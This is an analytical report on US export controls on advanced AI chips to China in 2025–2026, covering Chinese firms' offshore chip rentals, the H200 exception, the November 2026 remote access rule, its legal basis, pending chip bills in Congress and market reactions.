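Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, estimated in December 2025 that all the AI chips Huawei made that year together had about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to about 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was improving its chips and increasing production faster. McGuire supports the controls, and his estimate leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors, but their output would have to be very large to bring the Chinese total close to Nvidia's.

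Alibaba is more optimistic about Chinese supply. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2026 that chips from its subsidiary T-Head could already "fully" support training even very large models, and that its progress on domestic computing power was ahead of expectations. But he expected T-Head's production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028, so Alibaba may still have too few of the chips. Alibaba also plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives Wu a reason to praise it.

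Companies' demand for Nvidia chips also points to a shortage. ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on them in 2026 if it could buy them in China, up from about $12 billion in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. It would probably not have planned this if Huawei could supply equally good chips in the same quantity.

The total gap between the two countries is harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI surveyed known AI clusters in May 2025 and found that about 75% of their computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. But the survey covered only a small part of the world's AI chips, and Chinese companies have become more secretive about theirs. The survey also sorted clusters by location, so a cluster in Johor counted toward neither country, no matter who rented it.

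Nvidia's sales show a similar imbalance. According to Epoch AI's methodology, Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026, and the largest owners of its chips are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. ByteDance, China's biggest spender, plans to invest about 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026. Amazon forecast capital expenditure of about $200 billion for the same year, although Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) puts ByteDance's pace of investment alongside that of the American giants.

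### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies were already renting chips abroad before the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. Techzine reports that the Financial Times found a steady increase in offshore training after that, with Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies using data centers in Southeast Asia. People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese companies now train their models abroad and run them in China.

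The most complete public estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation that favours strict chip controls. 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, reports its October 2026 figures. Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power from rented chips abroad and about 22% from smuggled ones. The institute also forecast how the totals would grow if earlier trends continued, in numbers of H100s with the same performance:

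| | End of 2026 | End of 2027, on earlier trends |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| All other sources | 3.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

The estimate for rented chips is plausible given the known data center capacity. A million H100s and their servers need about 1,300 megawatts, while newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and GB300, could supply the same computing power with about 700. Industry sources put Chinese use in Malaysia at about 700 of 1,400 megawatts, and Chinese companies also rent in other countries. Part of the Malaysian capacity runs ordinary servers, so this comparison can confirm only the estimate's order of magnitude.

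The figures for other sources are harder to check. Subtracting smuggled chips from the institute's total leaves the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, which presumably includes Chinese chips and legally imported ones. Huawei's known output accounts for only part of that. Either the rest came from other Chinese manufacturers, stockpiles and older imports, or the institute's total is too high.

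Few of the individual rental agreements are public, and journalists learned of most of them from unnamed sources:

| Company | Known use or plans outside China | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 91,000 |
| Alibaba | Capacity agreements with Megaspeed until 2028 | Unknown; at least 136,000 if it used all the chips Megaspeed imported |
| Tencent | Most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka | Up to about 38,000 |
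| Moonshot | GB300s in Thailand; a $150 million agreement in Indonesia, since cancelled | Unknown in Thailand; perhaps 6,000–8,000 in Indonesia |

ByteDance's computing capacity abroad is the best documented. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes about 500 systems costing more than $2.5 billion, though most were only planned as of March. ByteDance is also the main tenant of another Malaysian campus. A site for it in Ceará, Brazil, will start at 200 megawatts and could approach 1,000. Some of that capacity will serve TikTok's video recommendations, which the remote access control exempts. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, as w.media reports, so it would need data centers abroad even without export controls.

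The Tencent figure comes from a December 2025 Financial Times report about Datasection, the Japanese company that owns the chips. The remote access control also applies to these chips.

The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* gives the value of Moonshot's Indonesian agreement but not the number of chips. At the late October price of $7.72 an hour per chip, $150 million would rent about 2,200 B300s for a year. A long contract would probably cost less per hour and so cover more chips. Even 2,200 could perform 10^25 operations, enough to train a large model, in about a month, allowing for normal interruptions and waiting. An agreement of this size would be about eleven times the remote access threshold.

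The first three rows total about 265,000 H100s, even with the generous assumption about Alibaba. That is roughly a quarter of the institute's estimate, so most agreements are still unknown, the estimate is too high, or both.

In the week before BIS announced the rule, several Chinese companies tried to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

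### Whether losing rented chips slows Chinese developers

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would delay Kimi K4 from around the start of 2027 to the middle of the year.

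If Moonshot released a model once a year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would then be only three months further behind on average, provided each new model were still as close to the American frontier at launch. It would fall further behind if it also learned more slowly, since researchers use each model to decide how to build the next.

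Moonshot's forecast is based on a complete loss of access, but the rule allows small rentals without a licence, and BIS may license larger ones. The forecast is also only an expectation inside one company, reported through unnamed sources a week after the rule took effect.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to constraints on both the computing power Tencent rents and the data centers it builds. His statement is stronger evidence than most because he had little to gain by exaggerating the problem to shareholders. According to 卫夕指北, Tencent has already withdrawn from some prepaid computing contracts.

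Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but delayed it. One person familiar with the model told reporters that the delay was partly due to better American safeguards against distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the computing restrictions could push the release into 2027. The Business Times treats the safeguards and the restrictions together, and it will be difficult to tell which of them slowed a particular model. They may also reinforce each other, because a developer that can no longer train on an American model's answers has to do more of the computation itself.

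A rough calculation from the Institute for Progress's forecast suggests that if Chinese companies lost all their rented chips by the end of 2027 and replaced none of them, they would have 6.0 million H100s' worth of computing power instead of 8.8 million, a reduction of 32%. If they kept the 1.0 million they rent today but added no more, they would have 7.0 million, a reduction of 20%. In both cases they would still have more than at the end of 2026, so a successful control would slow the growth of Chinese computing power but not reverse it.

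These percentages probably understate the loss for training, since companies rent abroad largely to train models. They can limit that loss by switching their Nvidia chips in China from running models to training them, and running models on Huawei or T-Head chips instead. Lau expects Chinese suppliers to be able to meet Tencent's needs for running models, which suggests that Tencent could do this. Smuggling could also increase. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips already in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about as much as 1.1 million H100s.

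The controls are likely to delay some Chinese models, by months for the companies that depend most on rented chips. Whether the delay lasts depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers expand production and which chips the United States sells directly to China.

### The H200 exception

The US government has also made it easier to sell China some of the chips it wants to keep Chinese companies from renting. On 8 December 2025, Trump said he would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 to China for civilian use. In January 2026, BIS changed its policy on license applications for these exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but more and faster memory, which is particularly helpful for running large models.

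The Bureau of Industry and Security set these conditions:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was already on sale in the United States.
- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau do not exceed 50% of its shipments for use in the United States.
- The sales do not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
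- The buyer secures the chips, screens its customers and prevents unauthorised remote use. The exporter must list remote users connected with China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment in the United States.

The performance limits allow the H200 and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit, but exclude all of Nvidia's Blackwell flagships. The 50% cap still permits large shipments to China, up to 500,000 H200s if Nvidia had shipped a million for use in the United States.

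The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must go to the United States before it can go to Shanghai. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than in Singapore, although the US government can inspect a site in Singapore more easily.

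BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together wanted about 400,000 H200s. But after Trump formally approved H200 exports to China on 13 January, Chinese customs told Nvidia that the chips could not enter the country. Later that month, Beijing indicated that companies could buy some but should give priority to Chinese hardware. By mid-March, according to US officials, Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies.

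McGuire called the January policy "strategically incoherent", and the figures support his view. An order of 400,000 H200s would have added about as much computing power as 400,000 H100s. That is two-fifths of what Chinese companies are estimated to rent abroad, and more than 500 times what one data center can now rent to Chinese customers without a licence. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance of the H20, which the US government had already restricted in April 2025. The United States also could not cut off access to the chips after a sale, as it could with a rental.

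Supporters of sales answer that the H200 is a generation or more behind and that Chinese dependence on American technology is useful. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025, when the government again allowed sales of the H20, that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch to Huawei's. This argument holds only if Chinese companies buy enough American chips to stay dependent but not enough to catch up, and nobody has published a figure for either amount.

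Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports limited the damage critics feared, at least in the first months. It also weakened Lutnick's argument, because the Chinese government was evidently willing to give up computing power to avoid the dependence he hoped for.

### Selling to the rest of the world

A more widely shared alternative is to sell American AI to as many other countries as possible. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, asks groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects the packages, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order's stated aim is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

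Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued before a Senate committee in May 2025 that the main factor in the competition with China would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". He cited Huawei's mobile network equipment, which many countries found hard to replace once they had installed it.

The comparison is imperfect, because mobile operators keep equipment for a decade or more while AI chips lose their value within a few years. Software is a better reason to expect a lasting advantage. A bank that builds its services on an American cloud platform will probably stay on it when the provider replaces the chips.

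The United States can deny chips to China and still pursue this program. BIS has said that it was promoting American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" while preventing its misuse, according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips*. But the controls conflict with the program in places like Johor, where a Malaysian bank or university now needs a licence for its own American chips. It can still rent from Amazon or Microsoft without one, so the licence requirement discourages local ownership more than the use of American technology. This suits American cloud companies better than governments that want computing power under their own control.

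### Whether limits help Huawei abroad

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, warned that American export limits would leave foreign markets to China. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, and Sacks wrote that "the full Chinese stack is here". The Malaysian government distanced itself from the project within days. The Commerce Department's warning that month about Huawei's Ascend chips probably made the project less attractive.

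Huawei has had few chips to sell abroad. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that most or all of Huawei's output that year would go to companies in China. If Chinese developers can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, they will want more of Huawei's, leaving fewer for export. In the short term, the remote access control therefore makes it harder for Huawei to replace Nvidia in Southeast Asia. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have first reacted by looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which also suggests that they are not turning to Huawei.

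Sacks's argument will become stronger if Chinese chip output grows beyond domestic demand. A Saudi or Indonesian buyer that has waited six months for an American licence might then accept a weaker Chinese chip that is available immediately. The Gulf company G42 did the reverse and gave up its Huawei equipment, but only as a condition of access to American technology.

### Whether scarcity speeds up Chinese chip making

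Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in May 2025 that "the export control was a failure" because it had given Chinese chip companies more energy and government support. After the November 2026 rule, Lau similarly predicted that American controls would "speed up" China's chip industry and that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic suppliers in the long run.

There is some evidence that Chinese companies are shifting to domestic AI chips. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. The survey concluded that the replacement of foreign AI chips was making progress and would benefit companies such as Huawei and Hygon. Many respondents were considering chips from Hygon and Cambricon, though Nvidia's remained popular. The survey is small, and the companies considering Chinese chips may not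 have bought any.

It is less clear that the controls caused the shift. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers. Beijing also obstructed imports of the H200 after the United States agreed to allow them, so it promotes Chinese chips even when American ones are available. It would continue to do so if the controls ended, but private companies would have less reason to cooperate.

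More demand also does not immediately produce more chips. Chinese manufacturers lack advanced equipment and memory, which separate American controls restrict, so extra orders may mainly lengthen the wait for chips. Over time, guaranteed customers make it easier to finance new factories and give engineers the experience they need to improve a chip and its software. Wu expects T-Head to expand in 2027 or 2028, which suggests that the controls have their greatest effect for one to two years. Supporters of denial think those years are decisive because AI is advancing so quickly. Huang's position is easier to defend if the competition lasts for decades.

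### China's official position

China's government rejects the controls. On 17 November 2026, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the remote access rule, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The warning came days before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, so it was also a negotiating move.

The foreign ministry had responded to the accusations against Moonshot in July. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said that China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools, which would disrupt AI development worldwide and serve no one's interests. He attributed China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance and openness to cooperation. The claim of self-reliance fits poorly with the reported role of Nvidia chips in developing K3, but better with Beijing's treatment of the H200, where the government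 accepted a short-term shortage of computing power to protect its own chip industry.

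## Whether the rules will last

A large data center takes about two years to build and connect, its chips then work for several years, and its loans may run longer. But BIS can change the licence rules for those chips within days. It filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on 16 November and put it into force on 19 November.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company decided in January 2025 to build a data center in Johor and install 2,000 H100s there two years later. Its expectations would have changed repeatedly before the building was finished:

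| Date | Event | Licence the company could expect to need |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | A licence or vetted status, because 2,000 chips exceed the small-order limit |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce Department stops enforcement | None |
| July 2025 | Press reports a draft for Malaysia and Thailand | Possibly one |
| March 2026 | Commerce Department announces a tiered licensing plan, then drops it | Possibly one |
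| 14 July 2026 | Head of BIS tells Congress there will be no replacement | Probably none |
| 28 August 2026 | Press reports a draft on remote access | Possibly one, if it has Chinese customers |
| 19 November 2026 | New rule takes effect | One for every chip, and another if it supplies more than 757 H100s to Chinese customers |

The company would have had to buy land and reserve electricity long before it knew which rules would apply when the chips were delivered. Even a licence would not remove the risk, because the EAR allow BIS to revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice.

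### Plans to replace the AI Diffusion Rule

In July 2025, the Commerce Department wrote its first draft rule since dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, and it covered only Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026, the department announced a worldwide tiered licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips. It withdrew the plan a little over a week later, before adopting it, because the American AI industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was also worldwide, was still in the written regulations at the time but was not being enforced.

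By late August, officials were working on the remote access control, about six weeks after BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there would be no replacement. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a small group had begun the work "in recent weeks", so it may have started soon after Kessler spoke. The draft targeted access through Thailand and Singapore, and Tom's Hardware expected the department to show it to trade groups as early as September.

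Kessler's statement was not necessarily misleading. Morgan Lewis reported that the administration would focus on "new rulemaking" instead, and the November 2026 rule is much narrower than a worldwide system of quotas. But a Malaysian buyer who took the statement to mean that no licence requirement was coming would have been proved wrong within about four months.

BIS has both loosened and tightened the controls since 2022. It made some chips easier to sell to China in January 2026 and harder to rent to Chinese companies in November. Morrison Foerster nevertheless sees a clear long-term trend, in which BIS has expanded the controls on China "in fits and starts". The history of the rules on Chinese companies abroad supports this view. The headquarters requirement has been in force since 2023, under two presidents, and BIS confirmed it in May 2026 when exporters thought it might have lapsed.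 Plans to restrict the rest of the world have been much shorter-lived because American chip companies and friendly governments oppose them. The restrictions on Chinese customers are therefore the part of the November rule most likely to survive, and the list of five countries is the most likely to change.

### How the government made the November 2026 rule

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but which BIS may revise after reading public comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. US agencies must normally publish a proposal and consider comments before a rule takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from that procedure.

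Comments can still change a rule. BIS also issued the China controls of October 2022 in interim form, and it rewrote the performance test a year later. The AI Diffusion Rule was another interim final rule, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing it before BIS answered the comments. Neither example suggests that BIS will give data center operators a considered reply before the licence deadline of 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster also points out that the industry had expected only some of the changes, so companies are commenting on parts of the rule they had little chance to prepare for.

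Officials had drafted the rule by August. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the text and that the rule could help it answer its critics. A hurried release could explain some of the unclear wording, for instance on whether the customers of one data center count together.

More strangely, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS itself announced. Other departments often influence export rules, but BIS normally presents the result as its own. The research fellow whom Stan quotes was surprised, which shows how unusual the arrangement was but does not explain it.

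One possible explanation is that the White House and the Treasury had lost patience with the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's public criticism of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over Megaspeed fits this account. Another is that BIS wanted companies to know whom to blame for a rule it had not designed. Either way, the officials who will decide licence applications did not choose the policy. Companies that want the rule changed may have to persuade the Treasury, which has less experience of export licensing and also leads trade talks with China.

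### Whether the law covers rented computing power

The Export Control Reform Act gives the president power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. It also covers certain activities of US persons, such as support for weapons of mass destruction. It does not mention the sale of computing power over a network. In August, Tom's Hardware noted that it was uncertain whether the Commerce Department had the authority to issue a remote access rule.

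BIS's legal position is that it controls the chips, which the act plainly covers, not the rental service. The strength of that position depends on where the chips are.

BIS's legal case is strongest for chips that have not yet been delivered. Sending an H100 to Johor, Malaysia, is an export or reexport, and BIS has long required licences based on what the buyer plans to do with the goods, such as build missiles. Renting the chip to a developer in Beijing is also a planned use. The rental would not itself be an export, but that makes little difference because BIS is deciding whether to allow the shipment to Malaysia.

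BIS has a harder case when the chip is already in Johor. The act defines an in-country transfer as a change in the "end use or end user" of an item within the same foreign country, so BIS has to argue that a Malaysian operator changes the end use when it replaces an Indonesian customer with a Chinese one. The operator could answer that it still uses the chip to sell cloud services, and that it remains the end user because BIS itself reasoned in 2009 that a cloud customer receives no hardware. BIS would reply that the control is meant to prevent a particular use, and that training models for a listed company is a different use from serving a bank in Jakarta. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

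BIS's case is weakest against rentals that began before 19 November, where nothing has moved or changed. It has only threatened those operators' future supplies.

Supporters of BIS's authority can also point to licence conditions, which BIS held in 2009 could restrict remote use. The Federal Register notice on H200 sales contains such a restriction. But companies agree to these conditions when they apply for a licence, and the November rule also binds operators that bought their chips without a licence and never agreed to any conditions.

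Opponents can cite BIS's own advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014. An agency may change its interpretation, but a court might ask why BIS now says the statute always gave it a power that it had apparently lacked for 17 years. BIS can answer that the opinions concerned services and that it has left them largely intact.

A court may never have to decide this question. The Export Control Reform Act excludes most BIS decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. When a subsidiary of the Hong Kong textile maker Esquel challenged its place on the Entity List, a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2022 that it could consider only whether the government had clearly gone beyond its powers, and it refused to suspend the listing. A challenger would find that standard difficult to meet when the statute is open to two readings. Data center operators also depend on BIS to approve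 their next chips, which gives them a reason not to sue. The question is more likely to reach a court if BIS fines an operator that then disputes the penalty.

A court defeat for BIS might not change much for long. If judges ruled that a new customer was not a new end use, operators could rent out the chips they already had, but BIS could still refuse to license their replacements.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

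The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act allows the government to control. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, whether or not the chip had moved or its use had changed. This would close two gaps in the November rule by letting BIS order an operator to end an existing rental, instead of threatening its future supplies, and regulate Chinese companies' use of chips inside the United States.

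The act would give BIS a power, but BIS would still have to write rules on thresholds and exemptions. The act also would not settle whether rentals before 2026 were lawful.

The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December, and news reports on the defense bill do not list it among that bill's chip measures. Opponents of the November rule can cite the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked the power. This is weak evidence, since lawmakers also pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and courts give little weight to bills that have not become law.

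### The chip bills in Congress

Three other bills were close to becoming law on 9 December, as parts of the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers try to attach measures that might not pass alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains provisions on the State Department, water projects and forests. To vote against the chip provisions, a member would also have to vote against all of these and the military's budget authority.

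| Bill | Main effect | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | In the negotiated defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires chips to have some form of location verification | In the negotiated defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales of chipmaking equipment and presses allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese factories | In the negotiated defense bill |
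| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS license remote access directly | Passed by the House in January; not among the measures reported in the defense bill |

The three bills took most of the year to reach that point. Lawmakers moved to add them to the defense bill in July, and by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Nvidia scandal then gave supporters what Hancock calls "fresh ammunition". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Representative John Moolenaar both called for the controls in the same week.

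On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the sponsors the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Huang had recently told a congressional hearing that some Nvidia chips had reached China despite the restrictions. He argued that China should be able to buy older generations of chips so that it would continue to depend on American technology. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that negotiators released the final text on 8 December and that the House Rules Committee was to take it up the next day, before votes in both chambers.

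AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, expects Congress to pass the controls within days with support from both parties. That forecast is reasonable because provisions are hard to remove from a negotiated text. Negotiators did drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips, a year earlier, but they did so before releasing the final bill. However, Techkoll mentions fears that Congress will tie the defense bill to a temporary budget, which could delay both. Trump could also veto the defense bill, as he did with an earlier one in December 2020, although Congress overrode that veto within nine days.

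One expert told Hancock in November that Congress had "limited direct power here" because the executive branch issues export licences. That fairly describes the present system, but the AI Overwatch Act would change part of it. BIS already refuses by default to license Blackwell chips for China, so the Act's ban would block few current sales. It would mainly stop the president from allowing such sales, as Trump did with the H200 in December 2025. An earlier House version would also have let Congress review and block individual licences for China, as it can with arms sales.

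The bills would do much less to make the rules predictable for Johor or Abu Dhabi. The remote access control, the five-country licence requirement and the UAE's list of approved entities would all remain regulations that BIS can rewrite. Under the Chip Security Act, data centers in both regions might have to prove where their chips are, and BIS would probably have to settle the technical details after the act passed. The MATCH Act would affect data centers indirectly. If it makes it harder for Chinese factories to expand, Chinese developers will have more reason to rent chips abroad, and operators will lose more business by turning those developers away.

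### The controls in negotiations with China

The US and China have bargained over export rules, even though the US government describes its chip controls as a matter of national security, which would normally put them outside trade negotiations. The clearest example concerns the ownership rule that BIS published on 30 September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by listed companies. A listed company could no longer avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary.

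On 9 October 2025, China expanded its own export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later, and each side agreed to suspend its new rules for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule from 10 November, less than six weeks after publishing it.

That suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it, and it is unclear whether BIS did. The Megaspeed listing two weeks later is a weak sign that the ownership rule had not returned. BIS named four Megaspeed subsidiaries, but if the rule had been in force, it would not have needed to name any that Megaspeed majority-owned. However, BIS often names subsidiaries anyway so that suppliers can find them. If the ownership rule applies, a supplier needs a licence to sell to Megaspeed's other majority-owned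 subsidiaries, but it may not need one if BIS extended the suspension.

BIS could suspend the November 2026 rule in the same way, and China has reasons to ask for it. Beijing denounced the three bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It also threatened countermeasures over the remote access control in November. The Trump administration has made concessions on chips before, including on the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 that December.

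Another concession would now be politically riskier, however. When Trump met Xi in September 2026, Schumer and two other Democratic senators held a news conference to press him over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Republicans such as Moolenaar and Scott also want stricter controls. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, Trump will no longer be able to offer Blackwell chips to China, and letting China rent access to them may become a more valuable concession.

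He could make that concession without suspending the remote access control. BIS decides these licence applications case by case, so it could approve most of them while relations were good and refuse them when relations worsened. An operator in Malaysia could then face a different policy without the written rule changing. BIS does not normally publish individual licence decisions, so competitors might learn of the change only when their own applications succeeded or failed.

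### Coming decisions

| Date | Decision or deadline | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 9 December 2026 | House Rules Committee, then votes in both chambers on the defense bill; the president can then sign or veto it | Whether the three chip bills become law |
| 3 January 2027 | The current Congress ends | The Remote Access Security Act lapses unless it has passed, and supporters must introduce it again |
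| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the November 2026 rule close | Whether BIS changes the threshold, the counting of linked sites or the country list; it has no deadline for doing so |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centers already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must have a licence | Whether they can continue without risking future chip supplies |
| 6 April 2027 | Approval of G42 and Core42 expires unless BIS decides otherwise | Whether the two can still import chips without a licence |
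| Mid-2028 | Earliest end of the ban on Blackwell sales to China, if it becomes law in December 2026 | Whether a president can again offer China these chips |

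## How markets and affected firms reacted

On 17 November 2026, the first trading day in Asia after BIS announced its new rule, one Malaysian data center contractor lost a fifth of its market value. That evening, Nvidia reported record revenue and forecast even higher revenue. These results are compatible because the rule restricts where Nvidia's chips can go and who can rent them, but Nvidia can still sell them elsewhere.

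### How a chip rule changes a company's value

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Its price falls when investors expect those profits to be smaller, later or less certain, and export controls on chips can have all three effects.

Export controls can reduce a chipmaker's sales. The clearest case is the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. Nvidia forecast revenue of $45 billion for the next full quarter and said it would have been about $8 billion higher without the restriction, a loss of 15%. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers and could not easily sell it to anyone else. A rule on Malaysia costs Nvidia much less as long as chips are scarce, because it can sell a GB300 refused to a buyer in Johor to one in Texas.

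The owner of a data center cannot move the building. If chips arrive late, its profits arrive late too. For investors who want a return of 10% a year, a six-month delay to all future profits reduces their present value by

1 − 1 ÷ 1.10^0.5 ≈ 4.7%

Losing a large tenant for good costs far more.

Data center builders depend on new projects, so a pause can hurt them even if every existing data center stays full. Power companies lose some expected growth, but most also sell electricity to homes and factories.

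Higher interest rates reduce profits for any owner that borrows heavily. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion, and its owner borrows $700 million of that and expects an annual profit of $50 million. If the lender raises the interest rate by one percentage point, the owner pays another $7 million a year and loses 14% of its profit.

### Reading a share-price move

A share can fall on the day of a new rule simply because the whole market fell. Analysts therefore subtract the market's return from the company's over a short period around the news:

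excess return = company's return − market's return

Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor that lays underground cables and builds electrical substations, fell RM0.66 to close at RM2.70 on 17 November, according to Awani's *Bursa Malaysia ditutup rendah*. The FBM KLCI, an index of Malaysia's 30 largest listed companies, fell from 1,588.03 to 1,575.15.

MN Holdings: −0.66 ÷ 3.36 = −19.6%

Market: −12.88 ÷ 1,588.03 = −0.8%

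Excess return: −19.6 − (−0.8) = −18.8 percentage points

The excess return depends somewhat on the choice of index. Measured against an index of 70 medium-sized Malaysian companies, which fell 2.1% that day, it would be −17.5 percentage points.

A short window leaves less time for other news to affect prices, but it misses any earlier trading by investors who expected the rule. The Information reported on 12 November that the Commerce Department was finalising the rule, so some investors may have sold before the 17th.

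Nvidia's shares usually move about twice as far as the American market, so subtracting the market's return from Nvidia's doesn't remove all of the market's influence. The shares also often beat or trail the market by two or three percentage points on days without important news, so an excess return of that size is weak evidence that any particular news moved them.

### The three dates in 2025

The table uses closing prices, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies represents the market. The January window starts on the 8th because Bloomberg News reported the planned rule that evening.

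| Event | Window | S&P 500 | Nvidia | AMD | Excess return, Nvidia / AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | 8–13 January | −1.4% | −4.9% | −3.7% | −3.5 / −2.3 points |
| End of enforcement | 12–13 May | +0.7% | +5.6% | +4.0% | +4.9 / +3.3 points |
| Draft for Malaysia and Thailand | 3–7 July | −0.8% | −0.7% | −2.3% | +0.1 / −1.5 points |

The effect was negative in January and positive in May, as one would expect if investors disliked the AI Diffusion Rule and welcomed its end. The January effect is small, though, and shrinks to about −2.1 points over two trading days after adjusting for Nvidia's usual sensitivity to the market. AMD had its own bad news on 10 January, when the bank Goldman Sachs downgraded its shares. Investors also had reason to stay calm, because companies had 120 days to comply and a new president was about to take office.

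Nvidia's shares beat the market by 2.7 percentage points on 7 May, when Bloomberg reported that the administration planned to drop the rule. This is better evidence than the more impressive-looking May rise, because Nvidia and AMD both announced large supply deals with the Saudi company Humain on 13 May. AMD's share price is less useful for 7 May because the company had published its quarterly results the evening before.

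The July draft had no visible effect on Nvidia's share price, and AMD's share price moved no more than usual. The draft covered only Malaysia and Thailand and might never have become a rule. Its effect on Malaysian or Thai shares would be hard to isolate because Trump announced new tariffs on both countries on 7 July.

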